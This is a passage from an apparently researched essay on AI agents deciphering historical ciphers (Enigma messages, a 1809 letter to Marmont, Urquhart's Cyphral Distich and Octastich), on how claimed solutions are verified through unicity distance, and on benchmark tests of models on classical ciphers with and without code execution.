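If the whole key was already known from December traffic, the model had little freedom to invent a reading. It could add or remove letters to repair the damage, but it couldn't adjust the table until German appeared. The ship's movements are another useful check, though less independent than they look. Allied ships were known to be in the Black Sea that month, and a model trained on the history could fill gaps with readings that fit it.

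This solution has less specialist confirmation than the others. Weierud vouched for the Enigma message and Tomokiyo looked at the Marmont letter, but Williams names nobody who had checked this one, and he writes only that it "appears" to be cracked. According to PCW Plus, prinz knew of no earlier published solution. Someone like Lasry could probably determine quickly whether this one is correct.

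### Tomokiyo's list

Many amateurs find unsolved ciphers on Tomokiyo's website, Cryptiana. He told AFP that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September (remarks also published in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026). He has written on the site that 2026 "will be remembered as a turning point" for breaking historical ciphers.

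Exact counts are scarce. Kitson mentions dozens of new solutions, some found with GPT-6 Astra and others with Anthropic's models. Church writes that Bourdeau alone had read or partly read more than thirty ciphers from these lists within a few weeks. Church's article is dated 18 September, so Bourdeau must have done much of this work before the middle of the month, and the new solutions probably began somewhat earlier than Tomokiyo's remark suggests. "Partly read" covers a wide range, from texts that are readable except for a few doubtful names to texts in which only a few words are convincing.

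The change was quick. In February, Cryptiana (2026) set readers a small puzzle from a Japanese television series. They had to break a 36-digit number into its prime factors, which gives

2⁵ × 3¹⁴ × 5⁹ × 7⁷ × 11¹³ × 13¹,

and then read the exponents as letters of the alphabet: 5 is E, 14 is N, and the whole spells ENIGMA. Tomokiyo remarked that AI had "failed in this simple task". He didn't name the model or say whether it could run programs. A few lines of code will factor that number instantly, so the failure may say more about a chatbot without tools than about what an agent could have done at the time.

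In April the list still included three ciphers from the correspondence of Emperor Charles V. A post on Cryptiana (2026) asked whether anyone could match them with a collection of Charles's known ciphers. The work is tedious because each known key has to be tried on each undeciphered letter, and it suits an agent well.

Tomokiyo told AFP that "some tough problems" might last for years because there is less relevant data to help AI with them. His earlier posts give an example of such data. A 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, contained a cipher passage that Tomokiyo thought might be too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov solved it by finding another letter, from 1578, with the decipherment written in the margin, as Cryptiana recorded in February. Without a companion letter like this, a short text may stay unread however good the solver is. Tomokiyo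 had similar doubts about a 1657 letter from the French minister Le Tellier. An 1808 letter from the American diplomat John Armstrong posed a different problem, because the key to many of his other letters doesn't work on it.

The missing ingredient in these cases is usually a document, and agents can only help with that if somebody has scanned it.

Tomokiyo was glad to see old problems solved, but he told AFP he had "mixed feelings" because AI seemed to have solved them so easily. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." These remarks are some evidence about effort, because both people know how long such work used to take and have no product to sell.

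### The cases side by side

The table includes the two Enigma messages for comparison.

| Cipher | Model | Time | Human input | Who checked it | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVUEH, Enigma, 1941 | GPT-6 Astra | About 10 hours | Open goal; accounts differ on later guidance | Weierud | Solution of the next message in the log; two copies of the ciphertext |
| FMNGI, Enigma, 1941 | Claude Opus 5 | Not reported | More steering than MVUEH | Announced by Weierud | Officer's signature from solved messages |
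| Letter to Marmont, homophonic, 1809 | GPT-6 Astra | About 6 hours, plus some of Church's evenings | One prompt, one image | Tomokiyo | 33 letter values from Tant's table |
| Radio message, ADFGVX, 1918 | GPT-6 Astra | None given by Williams | Message taken from a public list | No specialist named by Williams | Key phrase dated to December 1918 |

Each of the four solutions built on part of the answer that somebody had already published (last column): a parallel text, a signature, a third of the cipher units or a key. The agents were good at combining such pieces.

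### Patience or expertise

One explanation for the wave of solutions is that agents are persistent. On this view, the methods were known and the clues were public, and solving the ciphers only took someone willing to put in the hours. Church agrees. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," he told AFP, adding that ciphers like his often go unattended because historians have more important problems to solve. Schneier makes a similar point about another case in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier on Security, 2026), where he describes AI as good at work that takes a lot of searching and testing.

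There is good evidence that many old ciphers were neglected. In August 2025 Britain's National Archives published an unsolved letter of 1670 by the English agent William Perwich. Tomokiyo posted it on 19 September, and Matthew Brown sent him a solution on the 28th (Cryptiana 2025). Language Hat's *Perwich Letter Deciphered* says a team of cryptographers also solved it, using their own software and a lot of manual work. They noticed that six of the text's eight Qs were near the right-hand margin, and realised that Perwich had padded out his lines with meaningless letters. The letter was solved less than two months after it was published, having gone unread for about 350 years.

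Lasry's earlier work also shows that one expert with good software could find and solve overlooked ciphers years before GPT-6 Astra existed. In November 2023 he sent Tomokiyo the results of a search through manuscripts in the French national library. Cryptiana (2023) reports that fifteen ciphers were solved, most of which weren't on the list of unsolved ciphers.

The other explanation is that agents now supply expertise as well. Church's account is again the best evidence, although it contradicts his own view. If he had worked very patiently on the Marmont letter for the same six hours without an agent, he would probably have spent them learning what a homophonic cipher is. He would still have needed to know that simulated annealing works on such ciphers, how to score French text, and that a sign that ruins every word around it may itself stand for a word. The model supplied this knowledge,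 and Church says he had to learn very little of it.

Both explanations can be true of the same case, and which one looks right depends on whose effort is measured. Codebreakers as a group learned no new method from the Marmont letter. They gained labour, because an AI agent did the tedious reading of 1,300 tiny signs as competently as a colleague would. Church also gained access to a codebreaker's skill, which helped him more than the labour did. His position matters more than theirs for the question of whether experts are still needed.

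Solving a cipher that good codebreakers had tried hard and failed to solve would be stronger evidence of an agent's expertise. The Marmont letter isn't such a case, since the only recent attempt on record stopped because there was no ciphertext to work from. MVUEH comes closer, though a better copy had turned up two months before it was solved. FMNGI is harder to classify as long as nobody knows who supplied the crib.

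Of the four cases, the 1918 message is the best example of expertise, but it is also the least well confirmed. Lasry had failed to solve it, and so apparently had Schmeh's readers in 2017. Even here, persistence might be enough. An agent that tries every known key on every unsolved message, regardless of date, will eventually try a December key on a November message. The solution would look the same if the agent had used a codebreaker's judgement and decided to ignore the date because the day's own key had failed.

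### What the successes leave out

Doctors call a set of reports like these a case series, meaning a collection of individual cases with no comparison group. The reports can show that such solutions happen, but not how often attempts succeed, because nobody has counted the attempts. The same four successes could have come from eight people trying, a success rate of one in two, or from four hundred, a rate of one in a hundred.

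Failures are occasionally reported. In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, a paper on a disputed cipher by the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart, Jaff (2026) mentions months of attempts with other models that had produced no verified solution. Bourdeau's notes on the Marmont letter describe another failure. A different solver with a similar tool succeeded soon afterwards, thanks to a picture in an online journal.

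The best evidence about failed attempts comes from Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters with four enciphered texts, the last of which has never been publicly solved. People send their proposed solutions to its creator, Jim Sanborn, who knows the answer. Cryptiana reports that the number of claimed solutions grew to tens of thousands as people sent in meaningless AI-generated decryptions, and that Sanborn began charging fifty dollars to look at one. This was in 2025 or before, with weaker models, and many of the senders probably just asked a chatbot. Still, it shows that there can be many failed attempts for every good one, and for most ciphers nobody is counting the failures.

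Solvers also choose their targets, as the agent did with MVUEH. A hint on Tomokiyo's site that the Marmont code was probably small encouraged Church. The solved ciphers are therefore easier than the average unsolved one, and a success rate among them would not apply to the rest.

Tomokiyo's list partly answers this objection, because he compiled it before the agents arrived and without regard to what they could do. If solvers break most of the ciphers on such a list, they haven't just picked a few easy targets, though most of the list may have been easy. His remark is therefore stronger evidence than any of the four cases alone, even though it is a single sentence in a news story.

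The list would be even stronger evidence if it included how many runs each solution took, how much the solvers helped, and how many of the solutions a competent reader of the language has checked. Checking was already falling behind before September. In April, Tomokiyo noted on Cryptiana that a batch of newly reported solutions to Spanish ciphers still needed the attention of someone versed in Spanish.

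## How a claimed solution is checked, and the disputed Urquhart cipher

Trying every Enigma key would take a desktop PC millions of years, but testing one proposed key takes about a ten-millionth of a second. A solver may need weeks to find an Enigma key, but anyone can then enter it into a simulator and see whether the message decrypts to German. Solutions to most classical ciphers are also much easier to check than to find.

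A reliable check suits a coding agent, which can make hundreds of wrong attempts in an afternoon without harm if the check rejects them. A scoring program can do this without a person watching. It also guards against a weakness of language models, which can defend a bad solution as fluently as a good one. Many tasks outside codebreaking have no such check.

Somebody who tries enough keys on a short message will eventually get a sensible text by accident. A solution is therefore more trustworthy when the text is long and there were few possible keys. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out this relationship in the 1940s.

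### How long a message has to be

The unicity distance is the message length beyond which only one key is expected to give sensible text. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, gives the formula

U = H(K) / R.

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key, measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so doubling the number of keys adds one bit. R is the redundancy of the language, in bits per letter. A letter chosen at random from a 26-letter alphabet carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. Letters in real English are much easier to predict, as Shannon showed by having people guess them. Shapiro takes English to be 75 per cent redundant, which makes R about 3.53, and considers most other European languages similarly redundant.

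Each extra letter of ciphertext therefore leaves only about one in twelve of the wrong keys that still gave sensible text (2 to the power 3.53 is about 11.6). At the unicity distance, none of these wrong keys remain.

Enigma's 159 quintillion keys amount to about 67 bits, and counting the right-hand ring setting brings the total to about 72. The result is

72 / 3.53 ≈ 20 letters.

Army operators abbreviated and made mistakes, which makes their German harder to predict. At a more cautious 3 bits per letter, the unicity distance is 24 letters, so an 82-letter message like MVUEH should have only one sensible reading. It is also long enough to pass with a safety margin added. Shapiro cites a formula by James Reeds that adds 20/R, or about six letters, for 99.8 per cent confidence that no false solution exists. He also suggests that codebreakers might agree on a stricter standard of 50 per cent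 above the unicity distance.

A message can have a unique solution that is still hard to find. A program that scores only runs of three letters uses a small part of the redundancy, about 1.41 bits per letter by Shapiro's estimate. At that rate, an Enigma message needs about 51 letters for the right key to stand out, which may be why false solutions outscored the right one for the 27-letter message of July 1941. Copying errors can also hide a unique solution, and those in MVUEH probably did.

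False solutions become a practical problem near the unicity distance. Playfair is a hand cipher that encrypts letters in pairs using a five-by-five square, and a 1977 estimate puts its unicity distance in English at 22.69 letters. Schmeh set his readers two Playfair puzzles, of 24 and 22 letters. In *New records for Playfair solutions*, Bean and Helm describe scoring about four billion candidate readings of the first and 1.8 billion of the second. The candidates included "we are creating a bold pilot" and "the verdict would be half".

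Schmeh's messages were FIND DEAD DROPS BELOW BRIDGE and MONEY IS HIDDEN BEHIND HUT. The best language model that Bean and Helm used ranked them only in the top 2,000 and the top 5,000. Schmeh told them these ranges and said that both messages might be relevant for a spy, and they then picked out the answers by hand. Without his help, they could have offered a well-formed English sentence that was the wrong answer, and an agent could make the same mistake.

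The reading of a long text can be in doubt even when the key is known. In 1542 Cardinal Alessandro Farnese wrote to the papal ambassador in Spain in a cipher of unspaced digits. Klee recovered the key (*The Farnese letter*, 2026). In this key 73 means *d*, but 7 and 3 separately mean *n* and *m*, so the reader has to decide where each code ends. The first ten digits give *dopo la* ("after the") once the reader groups them correctly and drops a meaningless 9.

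### Counting the solver's freedom

Everyone agrees on how many keys an Enigma has. But when the type of cipher is unknown, the solver also has to invent the decryption rule, and each choice they make adds to the key uncertainty. Shapiro addresses this by counting those choices.

One of his examples is a French dialogue on love from the late sixteenth century, published under a false name. The first letters of a fourteen-line poem at the front spell THOMAS SEBILLET. If the volume had five such poems, and a name could run down either the first or the last letters of the lines, there were only ten places to look, so a coincidence is very unlikely. If the solver could instead choose any of the first ten letters in each line separately, there would be 10¹⁴ ways to choose, and finding the same name would prove nothing.

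A solution to even a tiny text can be convincing if it follows a narrow rule. An early reader of Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene* wrote YB: YRFGRE in the margin. Moving every letter twelve places along the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives LO: LESTER, or Lord Leicester. Only 24 such shifts exist, and Shapiro estimates the chance of an accidental solution at 1 in 458,000.

Solvers often give themselves more freedom without noticing, usually after they have seen something promising. The literary scholar R. L. Winnick found three lines in Shakespeare's *Sonnets* that each contain the letters of WRIOTHESLEY twice, and he took them as a hidden reference to the Earl of Southampton. He then tested sonnets by other poets and found the same pattern about as often, but he kept the claim, arguing that the letters stand unusually close together in those three lines and that the lines matter poetically.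 Shapiro calls such arguments "special pleadings" because someone who already has a result can nearly always find a reason why it is significant.

### The Cyphral Distich

Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist and translator of Rabelais, published *Logopandecteision* in 1653. The book presents his plan for a universal language, and at least some copies end with "The Cyphral Distich", a couplet in cipher written as two lines of 32 numbers each. The journal *Notes and Queries* published the cipher as an open problem in 1899. Schmeh included it in ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017), and two years later he invited readers to try again.

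The comments under ScienceBlogs' *Revisited Thomas Urquhart's encrypted poems* (2019) show how a solver starts adjusting a rule. A reader called Narga used the numbers to pick letters from a Latin line printed below the cipher. The first eight letters spelled ARS TENET, which looks like Latin, but the rest was less clear. Another reader, Thomas, noticed that the Latin line has 70 letters, the same as the highest number in the cipher. To get further, he also numbered the line backwards and switched between the two numberings after every five, seven, eight or ten numbers. A third reader, Davidsch, treated some groups of eight numbers as empty and added or subtracted values in others.

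All these changes were meant to save the first eight letters, and each gave the solver more freedom. Letters drawn from a Latin sentence also have the frequencies of Latin, so a short Latin word will sometimes turn up by chance. Narga and Thomas both admitted they were stuck.

In August 2026 Jaff published the solution that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 had found. After months of failing with other models, he had asked this one to solve any unsolved cipher. He encouraged it by telling it to look up Fable's best results online, especially in mathematics, and saying that a cipher should be easy by comparison.

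Jaff also told the model to avoid ciphers that people had already solved or that could support many plausible answers, and to leave alone the hardest problems, such as the last part of Kryptos. Ruling out ciphers with many plausible answers steered the model towards a problem whose solution would be easy to check. The model looked at several ciphers and dropped those on which it wasn't making progress. It reached its solution after 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), without intervention from Jaff. Elsewhere he writes that it took less than a day, so the 44 minutes may not include the time spent on other ciphers.

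Two clues in the book led to the rule. The cipher comes straight after 32 petitions, which Urquhart calls Proquiritations, and he emphasizes the number 32. A poem that accompanies the cipher promises the honest reader "his own heart's wishes", and the petitions keep ending in a wish, a hope or a desire. Each line of the cipher has 32 numbers, one for each petition. For the first number, the solver counts that many words into the first petition and takes the first letter of the word reached. The second number applies to the second petition, and so on. Each new line starts again at the first petition.

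| First line | Numbers | Second line | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 5 | MAKE | 25, 15, 13, 6 |
| GOD | 3, 27, 38 | HIM | 11, 20, 5 |
| UPHOLD | 32, 14, 21, 8, 66, 8 | THE | 1, 2, 12 |
| KING | 70, 39, 5, 9 | SUPREME | 1, 20, 20, 49, 20, 20, 35 |
| CHARLS | 12, 18, 2, 3, 56, 5 | RULER | 33, 4, 6, 8, 35 |
| THE | 1, 7, 3 | OF | 5, 33 |
| SECOND | 2, 13, 19, 3, 25, 9 | THIS | 5, 5, 18, 10 |
| AND | 3, 16, 6 | LAND | 3, 11, 32, 42 |

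Under this rule, the number 20 stands for five different letters (I, U, P, E and M) in the second line alone. Many people tried counting how often each number occurs, but that could never have solved the cipher.

Jaff calls the result "extremely self-verifying", pointing out that each line has exactly 32 letters, the lines rhyme and Urquhart supported Charles II. The royalist sentiment is the weakest evidence, since a solver can often find some historical fit afterwards. The letter count is stronger, and Shapiro's method gives a rough idea of how much stronger.

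English words begin with some letters far more often than others, so random words would yield an uneven mix of letters, and the redundancy is lower than 3.53 bits per letter. In a similar case, Shapiro treats a 23-letter French alphabet as if it had fifteen equally likely letters. The same allowance here leaves log₂ 15 − 1.17, or about 2.7 bits, per letter, which is about 175 bits for the 64 letters. If the model had tried a billion different rules, that would use up 30 of those bits.

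Jaff notes that one number fits the rule only if the Latin phrase *hinc inde* counts as a single word. Allowing one miscount, in either direction at any of the 64 places, subtracts another 7 bits and leaves almost 140, so the odds against a coincidence are still greater than 10⁴⁰ to 1. The estimate is crude, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to put the couplet in doubt.

The numbers offer mild further support for the idea that a person made them this way. In four places, both lines need the same letter from the same petition: the R of CHARLS and RULER, and the A, N and D of AND and LAND. Each time, the second line uses a later word. For the R, the first line uses the third word of the petition and the second line uses the thirty-third. A writer who didn't want to repeat a number might well do this, but it would also happen by chance one time in sixteen.

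### The Octastich

Urquhart left a longer cipher, the Cyphral Octastich, in *The Jewel* (1652), and Fable produced a solution for it too. In this solution, the number in position *k* points to a word on page *k* of the book. The result is an eight-line prayer that Charles may take his predecessors' place and rule over the English, Scots and Irish.

Some of the best evidence for this solution was published long before the solution was proposed. Under the Octastich, Urquhart told readers to add a "Decagram" gathered from his "Exskybalorum", another name for *The Jewel*. In 2019 Thomas guessed that a Decagram might be a ten-letter word, but he didn't know which word. The last ten letters of Fable's solution, AMEN SO BE IT, could be the Decagram.

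The readers had also noticed that small numbers are far more common in the Octastich than large ones, with 1 the most common. Schmeh suspected that the small numbers stood for letters and the large ones for whole words. The new rule gives a simpler explanation. According to the model's write-up, which Jaff published, Urquhart nearly always took the first word on the page that began with the letter he needed. Common initials turn up within a few words, so their numbers are small, but for the K of KING he had to count to the 162nd word.

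The fit is less exact than in the Distich. Of 275 positions that the model counted as readable, 231 point exactly to the first suitable word in an electronic transcription of the book. The other 44 are off by one to three words, which the model attributed to hyphenated words, paragraph numbers, an untranscribed Greek phrase and similar causes.

Adjustments of this size could invalidate the proof if they were allowed at every position. A solver who could move up to three words in either direction would have seven words to choose from at each position, or 2.8 bits of freedom per letter. That slightly exceeds the 2.7 bits of redundancy per letter, so the solver might be able to produce almost any prayer. But 84 per cent of the positions needed no adjustment. Specifying which 44 to move, and how far, takes less than 300 bits, while the 275 letters provide about 750 bits of redundancy.

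From position 159 onward, each number points to the page before the expected one. One possible explanation, from the model's output, is that Urquhart used one page twice or the printer repeated a number. The cipher has 285 numbers and the book has 284 numbered pages, so if Urquhart worked through the whole book, he had one number too many, and a single shift of one page would account for it. This is an independent reason to expect a shift, which matters because a shift in the middle of a text otherwise looks like a repair made to save the solution.

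Nine letters in the fifth line come out as CONERTHTO, which remains unexplained, although eight of them are exact hits under the rule. The last two could be the word "to", which would suit the following phrase, "this usurp'd authoritie". The model tried allowing for shifted pages, dropped letters and misprinted numbers, but none of these produced English. This failure is some evidence for the solution, because a rule loose enough to give sensible text anywhere would have given some here.

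### The objections and the library evidence

A refutation of the Distich solution appeared on GitHub, dated 1 September, one day after Jaff's article. A reader linked to it under the post on Schneier on Security, and another quoted an unsourced Wikipedia passage saying that somebody had looked at the British Library's copy of the 1653 book and found no numbers after the 32nd petition, only decorative flourishes, some Latin phrases and a closing statement.

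Jaff had worked from an 1834 collected edition. If the numbers were missing from the original, an editor or printer might have added them. Another commenter suggested that unauthorised early copies could contain dubious additions. The rule would still work in either case, but Urquhart might not have written the couplet.

The most detailed reply came from a reader called kjfriedo, who had told Schmeh about the Distich in 2014 under another name. In *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, a report on a Czech technology site, he confirmed that the British Library's copy lacks the cipher. But he pointed to a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland that contains the whole cipher, and to photographs published by the researcher D. P. J. A. Scheers. A library catalogue in New Zealand describes a third copy as having a differently typeset final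 section.

The printer therefore seems to have printed at least two versions of the last pages, one with the cipher and one without. Nobody has established which came first. The Scottish copy shows that the cipher was not invented in 1834. kjfriedo also reports that the rule reproduces all 64 letters when the petitions are in the order of that edition.

He then considered the Octastich less firmly verified, because of its unread letters, its page shift and the lack of free images of the original pages. On 10 September he added new evidence in the comments on Schneier on Security (2026). He had obtained scans of a 1652 copy of *The Jewel* at Glasgow, where staff had confirmed that the leaves with the Octastich belong to the volume. He applied the rule to the hardest passage in the scans and got the same nine letters, CONERTHTO, so errors in the electronic transcription don't explain them.

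The letters after the shift also agreed, beginning with the H, I and S of "this". One of these letters depends on how the reader counts a word broken across two lines. The Glasgow copy has no missing or repeated page around this point, so the slip is probably in the cipher itself. kjfriedo had not yet checked all 285 positions against the physical book.

Six days later, an anonymous commenter proposed that "Conerth" was a variant spelling of a family name, which would give "and Conerth to this usurp'd authoritie". The suggestion has the weakness Shapiro describes. With enough names and spellings to choose from, somebody can find a match for almost any seven letters, so it is better to leave the passage unresolved.

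David Oranchak, one of the three people who solved the Zodiac killer's 340-character cipher in 2020, had gone through the steps in a video, and on 7 November he reported on the same page that both solutions "do appear to be correct". He was still asking where to find the originals. He had traced the Distich only to 1834 and the Octastich to a study edition of 1983, although kjfriedo had listed older copies of both two months earlier.

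Two people have repeated the work and support the solutions, and the GitHub refutation has not persuaded either of them. The Distich is solved beyond reasonable doubt. The Octastich solution is very probably right except for the nine letters, and a complete check against the Glasgow copy would settle most of the remaining doubt. The printing history of *Logopandecteision* is still open, but it concerns how the cipher got into the book.

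### A machine key and a book rule

The dispute would have been much shorter with an Enigma message, because the machine's construction fixes the list of possible keys before the solver begins, and nobody can add a new key to make a solution fit. The 82 letters of the Enigma message MVUEH supply about 290 bits of redundancy, compared with 72 bits of key uncertainty, and the message header gave a separate check.

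No such list exists for book ciphers. A solver can count words or letters, include or ignore titles, go by page or by paragraph, and choose among editions. The figure of a billion rules for the Distich is a guess, and a sceptic may prefer a larger one. But each tenfold increase weakens the evidence by only 3.3 bits, so the sceptic would need an absurd number of rules to attribute the couplet to chance. The Distich is also almost the same length as FMNGI, the second Enigma message, which has 63 letters.

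Codebreakers like to test a newly found Enigma key on other messages from the same day, because the solver could not have adjusted it to fit them. The Octastich provided a similar test of Urquhart's rule. When the model replaced the petitions with pages, the rule produced another prayer for the same king, from a different book and from numbers that had not been used to find the rule. This test was less strict than one with a fixed key, because the model had to make that change and then add the page shift, but a rule that fitted the Distich only by luck would still have produced nonsense.

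The claimed Urquhart solution took longer to check than the MVUEH key, which anyone can confirm in a few seconds with a free simulator. A model found the Distich rule for the Urquhart ciphers in 44 minutes, and people then spent weeks looking for the right copies of two seventeenth-century books.

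## Controlled tests of models on ciphers, with and without code

Controlled tests can measure a success rate, which case reports can't. Researchers encipher the texts themselves, so they know every answer and can count every failure. They can also change one condition at a time, such as whether the model may run programs. In most of the tests on classical ciphers, the models could not run programs and had to decipher each text letter by letter in their written reasoning, whereas the agents working on Enigma used a simulator to do the deciphering.

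### Deciphering by reasoning alone

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used 262 short texts that people might want to keep secret, such as a name with a passport number. Each text was enciphered separately with nine methods, which gave 2,358 problems. For each problem, the model saw three other texts alongside their enciphered versions. It had to work out the rule and use it to decipher a new ciphertext, and an answer counted only if every character was right.

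The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine ciphers.

| Cipher | What it does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 | Moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet | 83 | 60 | 73 | 38 |
| Atbash | Swaps A with Z, B with Y, and so on | 75 | 79 | 59 | 3 |
| Polybius | Replaces each letter with its coordinates in a grid | 73 | 79 | 44 | 0 |
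| Reverse | Writes the text backwards | 64 | 15 | 11 | 25 |
| SwapPairs | Swaps each pair of neighbouring characters | 7 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| Vigenère | Moves each letter by an amount set by a keyword | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| All nine ciphers | | 45 | 41 | 26 | 9 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, and five of the sixteen models in the results scored below 1 per cent. These scores are low for such easy problems, since a codebreaker with three solved messages in the same key would have almost nothing left to do. In a Vigenère cipher, for example, an E that has become an H has moved three places, which gives one letter of the keyword, and the letters after it give the rest.

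OpenAI's o1 handled Atbash correctly 79 per cent of the time but wrote a text backwards correctly only 15 per cent of the time. The low score on reversed text suggests that o1 had trouble producing more than a hundred characters in an unfamiliar order without a slip, since it is very unlikely to have misinterpreted such a simple task. A one-line program can reverse the text perfectly.

Li and colleagues partly separated finding the rule from applying it by telling the models, in one experiment, which cipher they were facing. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 26 to 58 per cent, which means that much of its difficulty had been in finding the rule. Claude gained only five points, so either it had already found most of the rules or it could not apply them even when it knew them. Its score of 7 per cent on SwapPairs suggests that the second explanation accounts for many of its failures.

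Most models did worse on longer texts. o1's score fell from 48 per cent on texts averaging 70 characters to 34 per cent on texts averaging 182, while Claude's fell by less than one percentage point. Extra text helps a human codebreaker or a scoring program, but it gives a model working without a program more chances to make mistakes.

The models also sometimes deciphered part of a text and guessed the rest, filling in words that suited the meaning, including synonyms of the correct ones. To measure this, Li and colleagues added noise to the forty texts with the most predictable wording. Claude's score dropped from 59 to 25 per cent. Names, which are hard to guess from context, accounted for more than a quarter of the best models' errors.

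Such guessing would harm historical work. A model that deciphered by guessing plausible words might well have corrected BTTE and WASCHBBSCH in the plaintext of MVUEH, hiding the operator's mistakes. A simulator preserves them because it applies the same substitutions whether or not the result is correct German.

### Familiar and unfamiliar ciphers

A second test gave the models less help. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) enciphered 501 texts with nine methods and asked models to decrypt them. The models were not told which method had been used, and in the basic version they saw no examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 98 per cent of the Caesar ciphers exactly right, 96 per cent of the Morse code and 92 per cent of the Atbash, but 1 per cent or less on each of the other six methods. GPT-4o showed the same pattern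 with lower scores, getting 66 per cent on Caesar, 81 per cent on Morse and 12 per cent on Atbash.

One of those six failures was unavoidable because the test included AES, a modern standard cipher, with a random 128-bit key, and nobody can read such a message without the key. Leaving AES out raises Claude's average from 32 to 36 per cent. The zeros on Playfair and on the rail fence, a simple rearrangement of letters, are more informative because amateurs solve both by hand.

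Maskey and colleagues conclude that models can decrypt only methods common in their training text. The Caesar cipher in the test always moved letters by three places, the version used in popular introductions. Their best evidence is the Bacon cipher, which replaces each letter with a fixed group of five characters. It is in principle no harder than Morse code, but it appears far less often in ordinary writing, and all six models in the results scored zero on it. The Bacon cipher also breaks a text into about eight times as many tokens, so rarity may not fully explain the scores.

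Models of o1's generation could sometimes learn a new cipher rule from examples, though they did much better with familiar rules. The CipherBank test included ciphers that Li and colleagues had invented for it. Claude solved 58 per cent of the problems in one of them, ParityShift, after seeing three examples. In another, DualAvgCode, o1 solved 50 per cent and Claude solved 5 per cent. o1's result is less clear evidence of learning a new rule, because Li and colleagues had based DualAvgCode on a puzzle that OpenAI used to demonstrate o1, and o1 may have been trained on similar puzzles.

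All of these scores come from models from 2024 and early 2025 that their makers have since replaced, so the scores do not show what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 could do without a program. *Rashid* (2026), a paper about how models learn a language from a prompt, reports a similar result for a newer model, GPT-5.1. The model received texts in languages such as Hindi, Turkish and French, with the letters replaced according to a fixed scheme, and had to guess the language and undo the cipher. It kept guessing English, even for the French, and failed to decipher the texts.

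Six months after that paper, GPT-6 Astra deciphered the letter to Marmont, which is also in French but uses a much harder cipher. It used a search program and statistics from French novels. It was also a newer model, and it had been given the language, either by Church or on the plate. The improvement could have come from the program, the model or the extra information, and the two results can't show how much each contributed.

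### Recognising a cipher

A codebreaker who doesn't know the type of cipher has to identify it before choosing a method. Most of the messages solved in September 2026 were already labelled as Enigma or ADFGVX in the lists, so only Urquhart's ciphers still had to be identified.

Bastian, Esslinger and colleagues tested how well models could identify a cipher from 100 characters of ciphertext, and reported the results in *Enhancing Classical Cipher Type Detection* at the HistoCrypt conference on historical ciphers in June 2025. There were 61 possible answers: 55 ciphers standardised by the American Cryptogram Association, five cipher machines including Enigma, and unenciphered English. The prompt contained twenty samples of each type and a model-written explanation of each type's features. With this prompt, GPT-4o was right 19 per cent of the time, compared with under 2 per cent for random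 guessing.

Its score rose to 58 per cent when Bastian and colleagues sorted the ciphers into twelve groups and asked about one group at a time, but the sorting took expert knowledge. The score is also based on only 60 answers, 35 of them correct, from five rounds of twelve texts.

NCID, a program built for this task and trained on millions of ciphertexts, did much better, scoring 76 per cent on the 61 types and 94 per cent on the groups. The comparison favours NCID somewhat, because its test texts ran up to 1,000 characters and longer texts are easier to tell apart. But much of its advantage probably comes from exact counting, which it uses to calculate measures such as the index of coincidence, the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. The language models were prompted to use this measure too, but without a program they could only estimate it.

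An agent could compute the index of coincidence in a few lines of Python, or use NCID, which is free on the web. The 19 per cent figure therefore comes from testing under a restriction that no user of a coding agent has to accept.

A year later, the same conference series published a more encouraging study. In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) tried GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on old postcards with enciphered messages, mostly simple substitutions. The models had to transcribe the handwriting or symbols from a picture, then decipher the result. Antal and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could do most of these tasks with "acceptable quality" and could help researchers with no special training in using AI.

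This supports Church's account of the Marmont letter, in which one model did both the transcription and the codebreaking. But Antal and colleagues picked typical postcards to illustrate each step, so their study gives no success rate. The people judging the output also knew historical ciphers well, and a beginner might not notice transcription errors.

### What changes when a model can run programs

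A model that can run code can write a program to reverse a text or count its letters instead of doing so itself. The computer runs the program the same way every time, which should remove the copying errors that dominate the tests described so far. The model still has to decide what the program should do.

People who design tests also make copying errors. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes Caesar ciphers and invented substitutions among its tasks for studying when models use tools. One printed example gives CIPHER as the decryption of NWTPYE with a shift of 11, but the correct answer is CLIENT. The error may affect only that example, but a short program would have caught it.

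Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, come closest to measuring what tools add. They tested whether models could identify which of seven modern ciphers had been used to encrypt a file, without decrypting it. Random guessing would score 14 per cent. Three models given only the data averaged 31 per cent, while an agent that could run standard analysis tools on the same 127 files scored 41 per cent.

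The ten-point gain is weak evidence that the tools helped. Ibrahim and Salama ran the agent through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, instead of giving tools to the same three models, so some of the difference may come from the model. The best of the three scored 37 per cent without tools, four points below the agent, and with so few files that gap could easily be chance. On a larger set of files, a fixed rule based mainly on file size scored 47 per cent, better than the agent did with its tools.

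Tests on modern ciphers may also not show a large effect, because these ciphers are designed to produce output that looks almost random, which leaves a program little to count. Classical ciphers leave much stronger patterns in the ciphertext, so a program that can measure them should help more.

### Competition puzzles

Capture-the-flag security contests include cryptography puzzles in which the solver has to recover a hidden string, the flag. A computer can check the flag, which makes the puzzles convenient for testing agents. Most involve modern cryptography and a good deal of mathematics, so they are only loosely comparable to reading an Enigma message, but they show how agents perform when they have to write working code.

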